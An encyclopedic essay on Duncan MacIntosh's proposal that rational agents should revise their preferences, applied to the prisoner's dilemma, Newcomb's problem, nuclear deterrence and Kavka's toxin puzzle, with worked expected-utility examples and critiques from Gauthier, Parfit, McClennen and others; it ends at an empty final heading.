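# Duncan MacIntosh's preference-revision solution to the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem

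## The two problems and David Gauthier's answer

Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University in Canada, argues that a rational person who would get more of what she wants by wanting something else should change what she wants, then act on her new preferences. He considers both steps rational by the ordinary standard of doing what best serves the preferences one has at the time. From the start, he was responding to the philosopher David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He first sketched the idea in *Two Gauthiers?* (1989). He worked it out for the prisoner's dilemma in *Preference's Progress* (1991) and *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1991), and for nuclear deterrence in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) and *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992). In *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993), he also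 applied it to Newcomb's problem and answered objections. He returned to it in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2013), with new criticism of Gauthier.

### Expected utility and the prisoner's dilemma

Instrumental rationality, on the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), is a matter of adopting suitable means to one's ends. Decision theorists make this exact with utilities, numbers that stand higher the more strongly an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over the outcomes it might bring about, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

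EU(option) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

On the standard theory, which MacIntosh calls the "received theory", a choice is rational if and only if it maximizes expected utility given the preferences the agent has when choosing. The agent need not be selfish. If she cares more about her neighbour's comfort than her own, her utilities reflect that.

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known case in which two people who each follow the standard theory do badly. In the usual story, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to confess. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. In MacIntosh's version, each prisoner gets 3 units of utility if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. They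 choose once, neither choice affects the other, and they will have no later dealings in which a good reputation could help them.

Suppose one prisoner thinks the other will cooperate with probability p. Her expected utility is 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p if she cooperates and 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p if she defects. Defecting is better by one unit whatever p is, so she does not need to estimate p. Philosophers call this a dominance argument. It applies equally to the other prisoner, so both defect and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Promising to cooperate does not help, because each still wants only the shortest sentence and would therefore break the promise, and both know this.

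### Newcomb's problem in two versions

Newcomb's problem involves only one chooser. In the usual version, which *Two-boxing is irrational* credits to Robert Nozick, she faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A nearly infallible predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box, and left the box empty if he expected her to two-box.

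Dominance favours two-boxing because, whether or not the money is there, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than one. But if the predictor is right 99 times in 100, one-boxers can expect $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. Philosophers have not settled which argument is right. The answer depends partly on what the probabilities in the formula measure. MacIntosh's 2013 definition counts the outcomes an action might *cause*, and taking one box now does not cause money to appear in it.

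In Gauthier's version, from a paper of 1988–89, the agent has a chance to change her character before the predictor inspects it, so she can now cause the million to be there. Even a convinced two-boxer therefore has reason to become someone who will take one box. This leaves open whether it is rational to actually leave the $1,000 behind when the boxes are in front of her. MacIntosh calls any such case a paradoxical choice situation, one in which an agent gains by intending an action that she would not gain by performing. A prisoner's dilemma is also a paradoxical choice situation once the prisoners can shape their characters beforehand and read each other's.

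### Constrained maximization

Gauthier was looking for the foundations of morality. In his view, everyone does better if all follow a moral rule than if nobody does, but each person does better still by breaking it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if cooperating in the dilemma could be shown to be rational, keeping commitments to other people could be too.

Gauthier therefore considered a longer game. Each agent first adopts a disposition, meaning a settled readiness to choose in a certain way. The agents then meet and examine each other before separating and choosing whether to cooperate. Gauthier's case is clearest under transparency, the assumption that each can see the other's preferences or dispositions before choosing. In his book he assumed only that people are translucent enough to make deceit a poor bet. Each agent can see the basis on which the other will choose, but the choices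 themselves remain independent.

Gauthier recommends constrained maximization, a disposition to cooperate with those who share it, even when defecting would give a higher payoff, and to defect otherwise. Three characters would score as follows against one another, given the payoffs above and MacIntosh's account of how a constrained maximizer treats unconditionally generous agents.

| | Meets a constrained maximizer | Meets a constant defector | Meets a constant cooperator |
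|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximizer | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Constant defector | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Constant cooperator | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The constrained maximizer never does worse than the defector and does better among other constrained maximizers, so it is advantageous to become one. Gauthier's theory is controversial because it then counts an action as rational if it expresses a disposition that was advantageous to adopt. He placed "utility-maximization at the level of dispositions to choose" and judged particular choices by the dispositions they came from.

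That step has more support than its critics sometimes allow. If the point of being rational is to do as well as possible by one's own preferences, then a conception of rationality whose followers predictably get 2 where others get 3 looks defective by its own standard. The disposition also benefits an agent only if it will really guide her later act. A free and clear-headed agent will let it guide her only if she regards the act as rational, so Gauthier thought it inconsistent to approve the disposition and condemn the act. MacIntosh complains that to argue this way is to infer that something is true from the fact that its truth would be useful. He grants that this complaint may fail, because the rationality of an act might depend on usefulness even though truth does not.

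### The reversion problem

MacIntosh's own objection concerns the order of events. Suppose that after the two agents have inspected each other, he chooses first and she chooses second. Before he chooses, her disposition to cooperate is useful because seeing it leads him to cooperate. Once he has chosen, its only remaining effect is to make her cooperate, which lowers her payoff by one unit: she gets 3 instead of 4 if he cooperated, and 1 instead of 2 if he didn't. She would then do better with a disposition to defect. On Gauthier's principle, the rational act is the one that expresses the disposition it is most advantageous to adopt, so she should switch dispositions and defect. He can work this out too, so he defects, and they get 2 each, as they did under the standard theory.

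In 2013 MacIntosh named this the reversion problem and also raised it against a narrower theory that Gauthier published in 1994. In 1986 Mark Vorobej had made a parallel objection to Gauthier's views on nuclear deterrence.

An obvious repair is to make the disposition permanent. The philosopher Richmond Campbell read Gauthier in roughly this way, taking the disposition to be a stable reflex. Others could then rely on it, so the agent would benefit from acquiring it. But she would cooperate because a mechanism compelled her, against preferences she still had. As MacIntosh puts it, she would have "rationally causally configured" herself to behave irrationally. Permanence therefore gives others the assurance that a revocable disposition could not, but it does not make cooperating rational. It may seem unfair to fault her for failing to revoke a disposition she cannot revoke. MacIntosh takes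 this objection seriously and uses it against Gauthier's principle, which implies that she ought first to adopt an irrevocable disposition and later ought to revoke it.

MacIntosh also tries several rewordings on Gauthier's behalf. One says that a choice is rational if it expresses the disposition that has the best results overall. This seems to favour standing firm, because a person who was going to revert would lose the other player's cooperation at the outset. But which disposition is best overall depends on when she makes the assessment. Conditional cooperation is best from then on if he has yet to choose, but defection is best once he has chosen, because her disposition can no longer affect his choice. Another rewording says that an act is rational if it fulfils a commitment that was the condition of gaining some earlier advantage. Her commitment to cooperate qualifies, since it won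 his cooperation. Yet once he has acted, committing herself to defect is also the condition of an advantage, the extra unit that defecting brings. The two commitments conflict, and if the more recent one takes priority, she defects.

In correspondence that MacIntosh reports, Gauthier replied that an agent whose commitments would revert never had the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but he doubts that she can escape reversion merely by adopting a new way of choosing in the service of the same aims, because her desires persist and she goes on assessing her dispositions by them.

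Much depends here on when an agent is supposed to apply Gauthier's test. If she applies it only once, before the other agent chooses, then reversion does not become rational, and MacIntosh conceded in 1991 that cooperation might in that case be both free and rational. But Gauthier would need to explain why the test should be applied only at that earlier moment. The most obvious reason is that doing so benefits her, but it no longer does by the time she has to act. This looks like a serious gap in the defence of constrained maximization, though a theory that simply stipulated the earlier moment would not contradict itself.

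### Parfit's objection, and resolute choice

Derek Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, makes a separate objection that would hold even if dispositions never reverted. He argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and the robber, who watches him take it, sees that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational. But while the insanity lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts achieve nothing, since the robber was already convinced. Yet on Gauthier's view they are rational, because they come from an advantageous disposition.

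That is very hard to believe, as Parfit says. Gauthier had argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit answers that the policy requires only the disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side-effects. He also reports an objection by Shelly Kagan to Gauthier's original argument, which began from the standard theory and tried to show that we would do better to stop believing it. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's rival theory is false, and if the standard theory is false, it hardly matters which beliefs it would recommend. An online essay, *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, applies the distinction between dispositions and acts to Newcomb's problem, arguing that a two-boxer can envy the one-boxer's disposition, which brought the million, without envying her choice.

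Another of Parfit's cases led Gauthier to revise his view. A man on a desert island trains himself to ignore threats, so that his neighbour, who has a bomb, cannot enslave him. In a lapse, the neighbour threatens to blow them both up unless the man hands over a coconut. Gauthier first held that refusing was rational. He later held that one should act on a disposition only while one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. In reply, Parfit supposes that the disposition once saved the man's life and that rescuers have just landed. Refusing would still pass the revised test. The natural next revision is to say that one should act only on dispositions it pays to have *now*, but then a trustworthy person who could break a promise quickly and in secret ought to do so, which is the reversion problem again.

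Parfit can live with this result, since he sees nothing wrong with a theory on which people sometimes have reason to make themselves irrational. MacIntosh wants the cooperative act itself to come out rational. So did Edward McClennen, who discussed Gauthier's theory in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988) and whose own proposal was resolute choice: the agent settles on a plan and then carries it out because she settled on it, without changing her preferences among the outcomes. MacIntosh asks why someone who still wants the shortest possible sentence would keep such a resolution. He adds that resolving on one's own is dangerous, because the other prisoner may not have resolved on anything. (He is less sure that McClennen's 1988 paper is open to these complaints, and allows that his own view may be an elaboration of it.)

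A defender of resolute choice could say that having adopted a good plan is itself a reason to follow it. The question "why keep it?" has no answer only if every reason for acting must come from one's preferences at the time, as MacIntosh believes. He holds that every conclusive reason for action takes the form of maximizing on one's preferences, and anyone who rejects this premise can resist much of his case against both Gauthier and McClennen. For someone who accepts it, both proposals fail because their agents arrive at the final choice still preferring to defect while the other cooperates. MacIntosh concludes that this preference has to change.

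## MacIntosh's proposal in the prisoner's dilemma

To hold that a preference has to change is to suppose that preferences can be rational or irrational. Philosophers since David Hume have mostly denied this. On Hume's view there is nothing irrational in minding a scratched finger more than a catastrophe for the human race. MacIntosh does not answer with an outside standard of what is worth wanting. He tests an agent's preferences by those same preferences:

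- A choice is rational if and only if it maximizes expected utility on the preferences the agent has when choosing, and those preferences are themselves rational.
- A set of preferences P is rational if and only if there is no other set P* such that having P* would better satisfy P.

Satisfying P means bringing about the outcomes that P ranks highly, regardless of how P* ranks them. Most preferences pass this test easily, because wanting something leads people to pursue it, and so they tend to get more of it.

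A case from 1993 shows how keeping a preference can frustrate it. One person has many marbles, and another has none and wants as many as possible. The owner is tired of guarding his collection, so he offers her five marbles if she comes to want exactly five. If she declines, she gets none. By her present desire, five marbles are better than none, so MacIntosh concludes that she should replace that desire with a desire for five. An ordinary bargain would leave her still wanting more and looking for a chance to steal. After the change, she has what she wants and would not steal even if she could.

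### Choosing preferences, then actions

In the prisoner's dilemma, the other prisoner takes the place of the marble owner, since he will cooperate with someone who wants the right things. MacIntosh describes this as a non-standard dilemma with two steps. First, each prisoner uses her initial preferences to decide which preferences to have, and the other can see the result. Then each uses the preferences she now has to decide whether to cooperate or defect, and may do so in secret. Gauthier's game has the same two steps, except that his agents adopt dispositions and keep their original preferences.

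Ideally, she would have preferences that made her partner cooperate and still let her defect. But nobody who understands the game will knowingly adopt preferences that make him cooperate with someone who would defect. So the best she can do is want to act as a constrained maximizer would.

Changing her preferences avoids the reversion problem because, by the time her partner has chosen, she no longer has the old preferences that made defecting better. She now wants to cooperate with this partner, and going back to her old preferences would only make her less likely to do so.

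If a prisoner has not revised her preferences by the time the inspection ends, changing them can no longer affect her partner's choice. Her original ranking therefore passes the test again, and she is rational to defect.

### Why it is not enough to prefer joint cooperation

A prisoner normally ranks the outcomes DC, CC, DD, CD from best to worst, where the first letter is her own action and the second her partner's. The obvious revision swaps the first two, giving CC, DC, DD, CD. The economist Amartya Sen called a game between two people with the revised ranking the Assurance Game. He thought each would cooperate if assured that the other would, and that knowing each other's preferences and rationality would give them that assurance.

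MacIntosh denies that it would when the actions are secret. Give the four outcomes utilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that her partner will cooperate:

EU(cooperate) = 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25

EU(defect) = 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25

More generally, if the chance is q, cooperating is worth 10 + 30q and defecting 20 + 10q. She should cooperate if q is above one half and defect if it is below. But she can't determine q from the situation, because her partner is trying to make the same estimate about her.

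The exact tie comes from the even spacing of the numbers. If she valued joint cooperation at 100, she should cooperate whenever q was above one in eight. Even then, two sufficiently pessimistic people would both defect without making a mistake.

The trouble disappears if actions are public, since whoever moves first can cooperate and the other will want to do the same. But judged by her original preferences, the Assurance ranking has a second drawback, which is that she cooperates with people who would have cooperated anyway, when she would have served less time by defecting. Sen also described a more generous ranking, CC, CD, DC, DD, on which she cooperates whatever her partner does. A partner who still had the original preferences would exploit her, so she has no reason to adopt this ranking on her own.

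### The five-part ranking

MacIntosh therefore proposes a ranking that takes account of what kind of person the partner is. From most to least preferred, she should want:

1. to defect against anyone she knows has defected, will defect or probably will, and against anyone unconditionally disposed to cooperate or unconditionally disposed to defect;
2. that both have cooperated;
3. to cooperate with just those who are disposed to choose as if items 1 and 2 were their own first two preferences, and whom she does not expect to defect;
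4. to have defected against such a person while that person cooperated;
5. to have cooperated while her partner defected.

The third item gives her the main reason to cooperate. She alone controls whether she cooperates with a partner of the right kind, while mutual cooperation also depends on her partner. When she meets such a partner, item 1 gives her no reason to defect. Cooperating satisfies item 3, and defecting could satisfy only item 4. She will probably get item 2 as well, because he has the same reasons to cooperate. The table applies the ranking to four partners and scores the results by the original payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

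| Partner | What she does | Her original payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Has the same ranking | Cooperates (item 3) | 3 |
| Always cooperates | Defects (item 1) | 4 |
| Always defects | Defects (item 1) | 2 |
| Has the same ranking, but she expects him to defect | Defects (item 1) | 2 if she is right, 4 if not |

A constrained maximizer would score the same. The difference is that this prisoner does what she most wants to do every time.

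The last row covers a partner who turns out to be less than perfectly rational, or who is prevented from acting as he should. It also brings back part of the difficulty with the Assurance Game. If there is an even chance that her partner will defect, she now cooperates, where the simpler ranking left her undecided, because she does not know that he will probably defect. But if two people with the five-part ranking each firmly expected the other to defect, both would defect and both would be right. MacIntosh relies on their knowledge of each other's rationality to rule out such expectations. It is not clear that this knowledge can rule them out, since defecting would be the rational response for someone who expected the other to defect.

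The order of the list is also odd. MacIntosh explains it as a ranking of possible worlds, which implies that the agent would rather defect against a hardened defector, worth 2 on her old scale, than cooperate with a like-minded partner, worth 3. This does no harm once she has a partner, but if she could pick one, she would pick badly. She could avoid the problem by ranking her actions separately for each kind of partner, which would lead her to act the same way with any given partner. That would also fit better with MacIntosh's 1992 advice to change one's preferences no more than the situation requires.

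### Circularity and easy satisfaction

The philosopher Peter Danielson, who refereed MacIntosh's 1989 paper, worried that a preference for cooperating cannot depend on the other person having a similar one. If each prisoner wanted to cooperate only if the other wanted to, neither would want to at first, and nothing would lead either to begin wanting to. MacIntosh avoids this by defining items 1 and 2 without mentioning whether the partner shares the ranking, so that item 3 has something definite to refer to.

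She also does not have to wait for her partner to revise first. By the original payoffs, each gets 3 if both revise and 2 if only one does or neither does, so she loses nothing by revising alone. This assumes that changing her preferences does not itself reduce her payoff. If it reduces her payoff by c units, and her partner will revise with probability q, then her expected payoff is 2 + q − c if she revises and 2 if she does not. She should revise only if q is greater than c, so she again has to guess what he will do.

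A different worry, which MacIntosh credits to Danielson and three others, is that an agent who can choose her preferences might as well choose ones that are easy to satisfy. A prisoner could come to regard a single act of cooperation as the high point of her life, then cooperate and be delighted with any sentence. If that were allowed, no way out of the dilemma would be more rational than any other.

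MacIntosh replies that utility measures how strongly people prefer things and is not a commodity they want as much of as possible. When the prisoner considers revising her preferences, she prefers a short prison sentence. Coming to love cooperation for its own sake, with anyone at all, would not shorten her sentence, because it would give her partner no reason to cooperate. The philosopher Gregory Kavka, who refereed the 1992 paper, asked a related question, whether this was just stoicism, the advice to want only what one can get. The marbles case suggests that it is not. A stoic with no marbles would learn to want none, whereas MacIntosh's agent learns to want five because wanting five is how to get them.

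In a draft of a book, Danielson also worried that if players may revise their preferences, each might inflate his own to get more in return for a concession, and the other might respond in kind without end. MacIntosh answers that the prisoners have an interest in coordinating their preferences, not in outdoing each other. That seems right for the prisoner's dilemma, but it does not hold for every game. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver would gain by visibly coming to prefer a crash to swerving, provided the other had not already done the same. If both do it, they crash. So preference revision helps the prisoners partly because of the kind of conflict they are in.

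### Preferences and principles

Danielson and Richmond Campbell also asked whether the "preference" for cooperating is really a principle, meaning a rule for choosing in light of one's preferences. The question matters because MacIntosh had criticized McClennen's resolute agent for keeping to a plan that goes against her preferences. If MacIntosh's prisoner still wants the shortest possible sentence, but also "prefers" to cooperate when that makes it longer, then either her preferences conflict or one of them is actually a rule.

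MacIntosh answers that she still prefers a shorter sentence to a longer one, but cares more about cooperating with the right partners. He counts what she did as part of the outcome, along with the sentence she receives, so she can prefer an action for its own sake. She already has a single preference, that she cooperate if her partner is the right kind and defect if he is not, rather than forming a preference after she sees what he wants.

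This is consistent, though it makes it easier for an action to count as maximizing. In *Why do people cooperate?*, the economist Ken Binmore (2006) accepts that any consistent behaviour can be described as maximizing some utility function, and asks why fitting one to people's behaviour is not an empty exercise. His test is whether the function predicts what they do in new situations. He has experiments in mind, but a similar test can distinguish revised preferences from a mere disposition to cooperate. Suppose that, after her partner has cooperated, someone offers the prisoner a way out of her commitment. She would gladly take it if only an irrevocable disposition was making her cooperate, since she would still have her old preferences, but she would not want it if she had revised them.

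In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson sides with Gauthier and McClennen in favoring principles, and builds "moral robots" that do better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. This shows that the robots' principles are useful to have, which MacIntosh would not dispute. In 1991 MacIntosh had already considered machines that follow programmed rules and have no preferences. He argued that if a machine ranks its rules, the ranking plays the role that preferences play in a person, and that a machine whose chief rule was to minimize jail time should reorder its rules before entering a dilemma. On that view, the robots' success would support MacIntosh's position as much as Gauthier's.

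### Is the result morality?

For Gauthier, to act morally is to accept a constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. An anonymous referee therefore objected that if the prisoner most wants to cooperate, cooperating is merely prudent. MacIntosh thinks this confuses acting on one's preferences with acting selfishly. A person can prefer that others do well, or that she do what is right. He points out that even Kant required only that self-interest not be the motive. When the prisoner cooperates, she acts against her original interest in a short prison sentence, which defecting would have served better. MacIntosh contrasts her with the people Thomas Hobbes described, who behave well only because they fear a penalty.

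This is a good answer about her motive, but it is hard to reconcile with her ranking, which puts first defecting against certain people, including anyone who cooperates unconditionally. MacIntosh calls these people "suckers" and counts the freedom to exploit them as an advantage of his solution. When she does so, she gets 4 and the person who trusted her gets 1. If anything one can do in a prisoner's dilemma is wrong, exploiting that person surely is. MacIntosh says his agents do what is right because it is right, where "right" means what all the parties would rationally agree to, but it is hard to see why the victim would agree to be exploited.

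Constrained maximizers treat unconditional cooperators the same way, so the point does not favour Gauthier. MacIntosh could add that the best ranking depends on what other people will accept. If enough potential partners refused to cooperate with anyone who exploits the trusting, agents would do better with a kinder ranking, and his criterion would then require one. But the safety of trusting people would depend on the attitudes of these third parties. The argument supports a sincere preference for dealing fairly with those who would otherwise withhold their cooperation. That is a substantial part of morality, but it leaves out some people whom morality is usually thought to protect.

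### Has the game changed?

Game theorists can object that the payoffs in a game are supposed to reflect everything the players care about. On this view, two prisoners who have come to care about cooperating are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, so it is no surprise that they cooperate. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, defends the standard analysis of the dilemma, which he calls trivial, and argues that various attempts to refute it are fallacious.

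MacIntosh agrees that people who still have their original preferences, and cannot influence each other, should defect. His claim is about people who have those preferences, see a dilemma coming and can still change what they prefer. They use their original preferences to judge whether to revise them, so the argument starts from the dilemma.

The objection limits what MacIntosh can claim to have solved. The first step, revising one's preferences, is not a prisoner's dilemma, because a prisoner who revises loses nothing if the other has not. The second step, choosing whether to cooperate, is not one either once both have revised. His prisoners avoid the dilemma by revising before they act, and a prisoner who reaches the choice without having revised should still defect.

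### When preferences are hidden

The escape works only if the prisoners can see each other's preferences. If a prisoner's partner cannot see her preferences, changing them has no effect on his choice, and she gives up a unit whenever the change makes her cooperate. By MacIntosh's own criterion, she should keep her original preferences and defect. According to an online essay, *Moral Prisoners*, if both prisoners change their preferences but neither can credibly show it, each may defect because he expects the other to.

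Binmore rejects what game theorists call the Transparent Disposition Fallacy, the idea that people can reliably signal how they are disposed to act. He observes that newspapers routinely report successful deceit. He is criticizing Gauthier and the economist Robert Frank, but the criticism also applies to MacIntosh, because preferences are no easier to see than dispositions.

People need not be perfectly transparent for revision to pay. Suppose that a share s of the population has revised. When two revised people meet, they recognize each other with probability r and cooperate; otherwise both defect. When a revised person meets an unrevised one, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability f and he exploits her; otherwise both defect. By the original payoffs, the two kinds of people can expect:

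Revised: s(2 + r) + (1 − s)(2 − f)

Unrevised: s(2 + 2f) + (1 − s)2

Revising is better when r/f is greater than (1 + s)/s. Recognition has to be more than three times as likely as being fooled if half the population has revised, and more than eleven times as likely if only one person in ten has.

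## Newcomb's problem, nuclear deterrence and the toxin puzzle

Newcomb's problem looks like a good case for preference revision because only the predictor has to recognize anyone's preferences, and he is almost never wrong. Yet MacIntosh wrote very little about it. His 1992 paper mentions it only in the title of an anthology he cites. In 1993 he dealt with it in a few lines, alongside the prisoner's dilemma, nuclear deterrence and the toxin puzzle. He proposed that the chooser should come to prefer leaving the extra $1,000 behind. She will then take one box because she most wants to.

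### Newcomb's problem before and after the prediction

Those lines concern Gauthier's version, in which she can change her character before the predictor inspects it. Suppose she begins by caring only about money, and the predictor is right with probability a. If she keeps her preferences she will take both boxes, and if she revises them she will take one. In dollars, she can expect:

Keep: 1,000a + 1,001,000(1 − a)

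Revise: 1,000,000a

If a is 0.99, revising gains her $979,000 on average. Revising pays whenever a is above 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

Once she has revised her preferences, the dominance argument supports one-boxing instead of two-boxing. Suppose leaving the $1,000 behind is now worth $1,500 to her. If the million is there, one-boxing is worth $1,001,500 to her and two-boxing $1,001,000. If it isn't, one-boxing is worth $1,500 and two-boxing $1,000. She should therefore take one box either way. But if the predictor wrongly expects her to take both, she gets no money.

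In the usual version, the predictor has already acted by the time she hears of the problem. MacIntosh does not discuss this version, but his criterion seems to give her no reason to revise her preferences, because it compares the effects of having different preferences, and what she prefers now cannot affect whether the million is in the box. If the chance that the million is there is x, she can expect 1,000,000x + 1,000 dollars by keeping her preferences and 1,000,000x by revising them, so revising costs her $1,000 whatever x is. She is like the prisoner who reaches the end of the inspection without having revised. One-boxing would then be rational only for people who already had the right preferences when the predictor examined them.

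An evidential decision theorist would disagree, because she thinks the probabilities in the expected-utility formula should measure how likely each outcome is given that one chooses an option, whether or not the option causes it. Revising her preferences is good evidence that the predictor expected her to one-box, so it is worth $990,000 even after the prediction. But taking one box is equally good evidence, and she can do that without changing what she wants. She would have a use for preference revision only if both boxes were transparent, because her choice would give her no evidence about contents she could see.

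### The deterrence dilemma

MacIntosh's main example in 1992 was nuclear deterrence, in a form that goes back to Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). The leader of a nuclear power wants to minimize harm to everyone, including the enemy's people. The enemy can read her character, so she can't bluff, and he will probably attack unless she sincerely intends to retaliate. But if he attacks anyway, retaliating will only kill more people, because it will be too late to deter anyone.

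So she has good reason to form the intention to retaliate but no reason to carry it out. As MacIntosh describes Kavka's view, she is less than fully rational whatever she does. If she does not form the intention, she allows an attack she could have prevented, and if she does, she intends something irrational. Kavka allowed that she might rationally hand the decision to a machine or arrange to become someone who would retaliate, though he thought that by doing the latter she would corrupt herself.

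MacIntosh thinks she should come to prefer retaliating for its own sake if the enemy attacks. In every other situation, she should still prefer as little harm as possible. The enemy then has reason to fear her, since she would rationally retaliate. Wanting retaliation only as a means of deterrence would not be enough, because she would lose that desire as soon as deterrence failed.

MacIntosh compares expected utilities to show that her aversion to harm recommends this change. He assigns 50 to refraining from retaliation, because retaliating would certainly cause 50 units of harm. Having the retaliatory preference offers a 0.99 chance of saving 100 units and a 0.01 chance of an outcome with 100 units of harm. He assigns it 97.9, though these inputs give 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 98.

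The slip does not matter, but the comparison is awkward because the two figures concern different moments. The 50 is what she saves by holding back after an attack has happened, while the 98 is what she can expect before one has. MacIntosh argues that they are comparable because she cannot both have the preference and refrain. It is clearer to put both options before the attack and count expected harms. Suppose an attack causes 50 units of harm and retaliation another 50, and that the chance of an attack is 90% without the retaliatory preference and 1% with it:

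Keep her preferences: 0.9 × 50 = 45

Revise them: 0.01 × (50 + 50) = 1

Revising is much better in this case, but it would not always be. With these harms, the preference has to cut the chance of an attack by more than half to be worth adopting. If an enemy facing no threat would attack with a probability of only 2%, reducing this to 1% would gain nothing. If retaliation did ten times as much damage as the attack, the preference would have to cut the chance to less than one-eleventh of its original level. MacIntosh's argument therefore supports a retaliatory preference only against armed rivals whom it would deter enough to justify the risk.

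### Attackers whom nothing would have deterred

Suppose she revises her preferences so that she wants to retaliate, the enemy attacks, and she then learns that he would have attacked whatever she preferred. Her readiness to retaliate served no purpose in his case, but if she simply prefers retaliating, she will still do it. MacIntosh therefore narrows the preference. She should want to retaliate only against attackers who were less likely to attack because she was ready to retaliate.

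This exception does not weaken her deterrence, because sparing people who were going to attack regardless does not encourage anyone else to attack. Suppose one enemy in ten is of this kind, the rest respond as above, and she can tell afterwards which kind she faced. The expected harms are 45.5 if she does not revise, 10.9 if she adopts the plain preference, and 5.9 if she adopts the narrower one.

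Someone who attacks may still have been deterrable. In MacIntosh's sense, deterring someone means making him less likely to attack, and a man whose chance of attacking has fallen from 90% to 1% may still attack. The person who threatened retaliation must then retaliate against him, even though deterrence failed.

MacIntosh also stipulates that an enemy cannot help being one kind or the other. Without this stipulation, an enemy who knew that she spared the undeterrable would have a reason to make himself undeterrable, perhaps by handing the launch to an automatic system, or at least to look as if he had. She could respond by preferring to retaliate against anyone who had made himself undeterrable on purpose, but this would help only if he expected it before he did so. It therefore matters who commits first, as it does in Chicken.

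### The toxin puzzle

In Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account before it is time to drink, and she can keep it without drinking. She would happily accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But she knows that by tomorrow afternoon she will have nothing to gain by drinking, so it is hard to see how she can intend tonight to do it.

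MacIntosh answers that she should come to prefer drinking the toxin. She then gets the million in the morning and drinks willingly in the afternoon. An obvious objection is that the nausea will be just as unpleasant as before. He replies that people can prefer to have an experience they find unpleasant, as a penitent does when he thinks his suffering befits his sins.

Kavka's rules make the toxin puzzle harder than deterrence, because they forbid the woman to hire a hypnotist to implant the intention or to arrange outside incentives. A leader who cannot change her preferences just by seeing the advantage of doing so could have someone condition her, if the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. The woman in the puzzle has to change her preferences directly or go without the money. MacIntosh allows that human psychology may make this impossible for some people. He says they have an excuse, though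 they are not ideally rational, and they would be foolish to sign a contract for a house expecting to win the million.

### Changing as little as possible

If she came to love nausea in general, she would get the million but then keep making herself sick for the rest of her life. MacIntosh therefore adds the rule that a revision should be the "minimum mutilation required". Since most preferences help bring about their own satisfaction, she has reason to keep each one wherever it still does. The new preferences should lead to the same behaviour as the old ones except in the case that called for the change.

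So she should go on avoiding all nausea except nausea she had to commit to in order to get a million dollars. The leader should go on hating harm except when it is part of retaliating against a deterrable attacker. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser should stay as greedy as before about everything except this $1,000. The rule presumably also limits how strong the new preference should be, because a woman who wanted to drink the toxin more than anything else would drink it even if her child had to go to hospital that afternoon.

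MacIntosh argues that the agent in the toxin puzzle can coherently hate one bout of nausea and want another that feels exactly the same, because the one she wants includes her intention of the night before and the reward for it. She used to be indifferent to that difference and now cares about it. She also treats like cases alike, because she would want to drink again if the billionaire repeated his offer.

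This makes the preference coherent, but it also brings MacIntosh closer to his rivals. The narrower the exception, the more her new preference looks like a wish to keep her commitment. In 2013 MacIntosh himself described the revised values as giving priority to keeping certain kinds of commitments. McClennen's resolute agent would drink the toxin for much the same reason. The remaining difference is whether the agent wants to drink it.

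### Drinking without wanting to

Gauthier thought she should drink the toxin without changing her preferences. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he imagines that she could convince the donor by having herself strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth and a timer that releases the toxin in the morning. The million dollars would be worth the extra night of misery. But she would do better still to just make up her mind to drink and avoid the night on the couch. His opponents agree, but say this shows only that making up her mind would be useful. Gauthier replies that, on their theory, a rational person ends up trying to outwit her own rationality.

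Some recent defenders of rational choice theory also deny that she needs new preferences. They argue that she should judge her plan by everything she stands to gain over the whole episode, including the million, so the usual theory is not self-defeating in such cases. Suppose the billionaire pays a million dollars to anyone who intends tonight to give him back one dollar tomorrow. It seems absurd that a rational person could not collect the million. These defenders add that this depends on how much control a person has over her intentions.

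The one-dollar case is persuasive, but it does not show that revision is unnecessary on the standard theory as MacIntosh defines it. When the time comes to hand over the dollar, she has the million either way, and by her original preferences she does better to keep the dollar. Counting the million as a reason to hand over the dollar means judging an act by benefits it can no longer affect, which is close to what Gauthier proposed. The example may also be persuasive partly because most people would want to give the dollar back. Anyone who cares about keeping her word, or feels grateful to the billionaire, already has a preference that makes giving it back rational.

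### Why Gauthier gave up on threats

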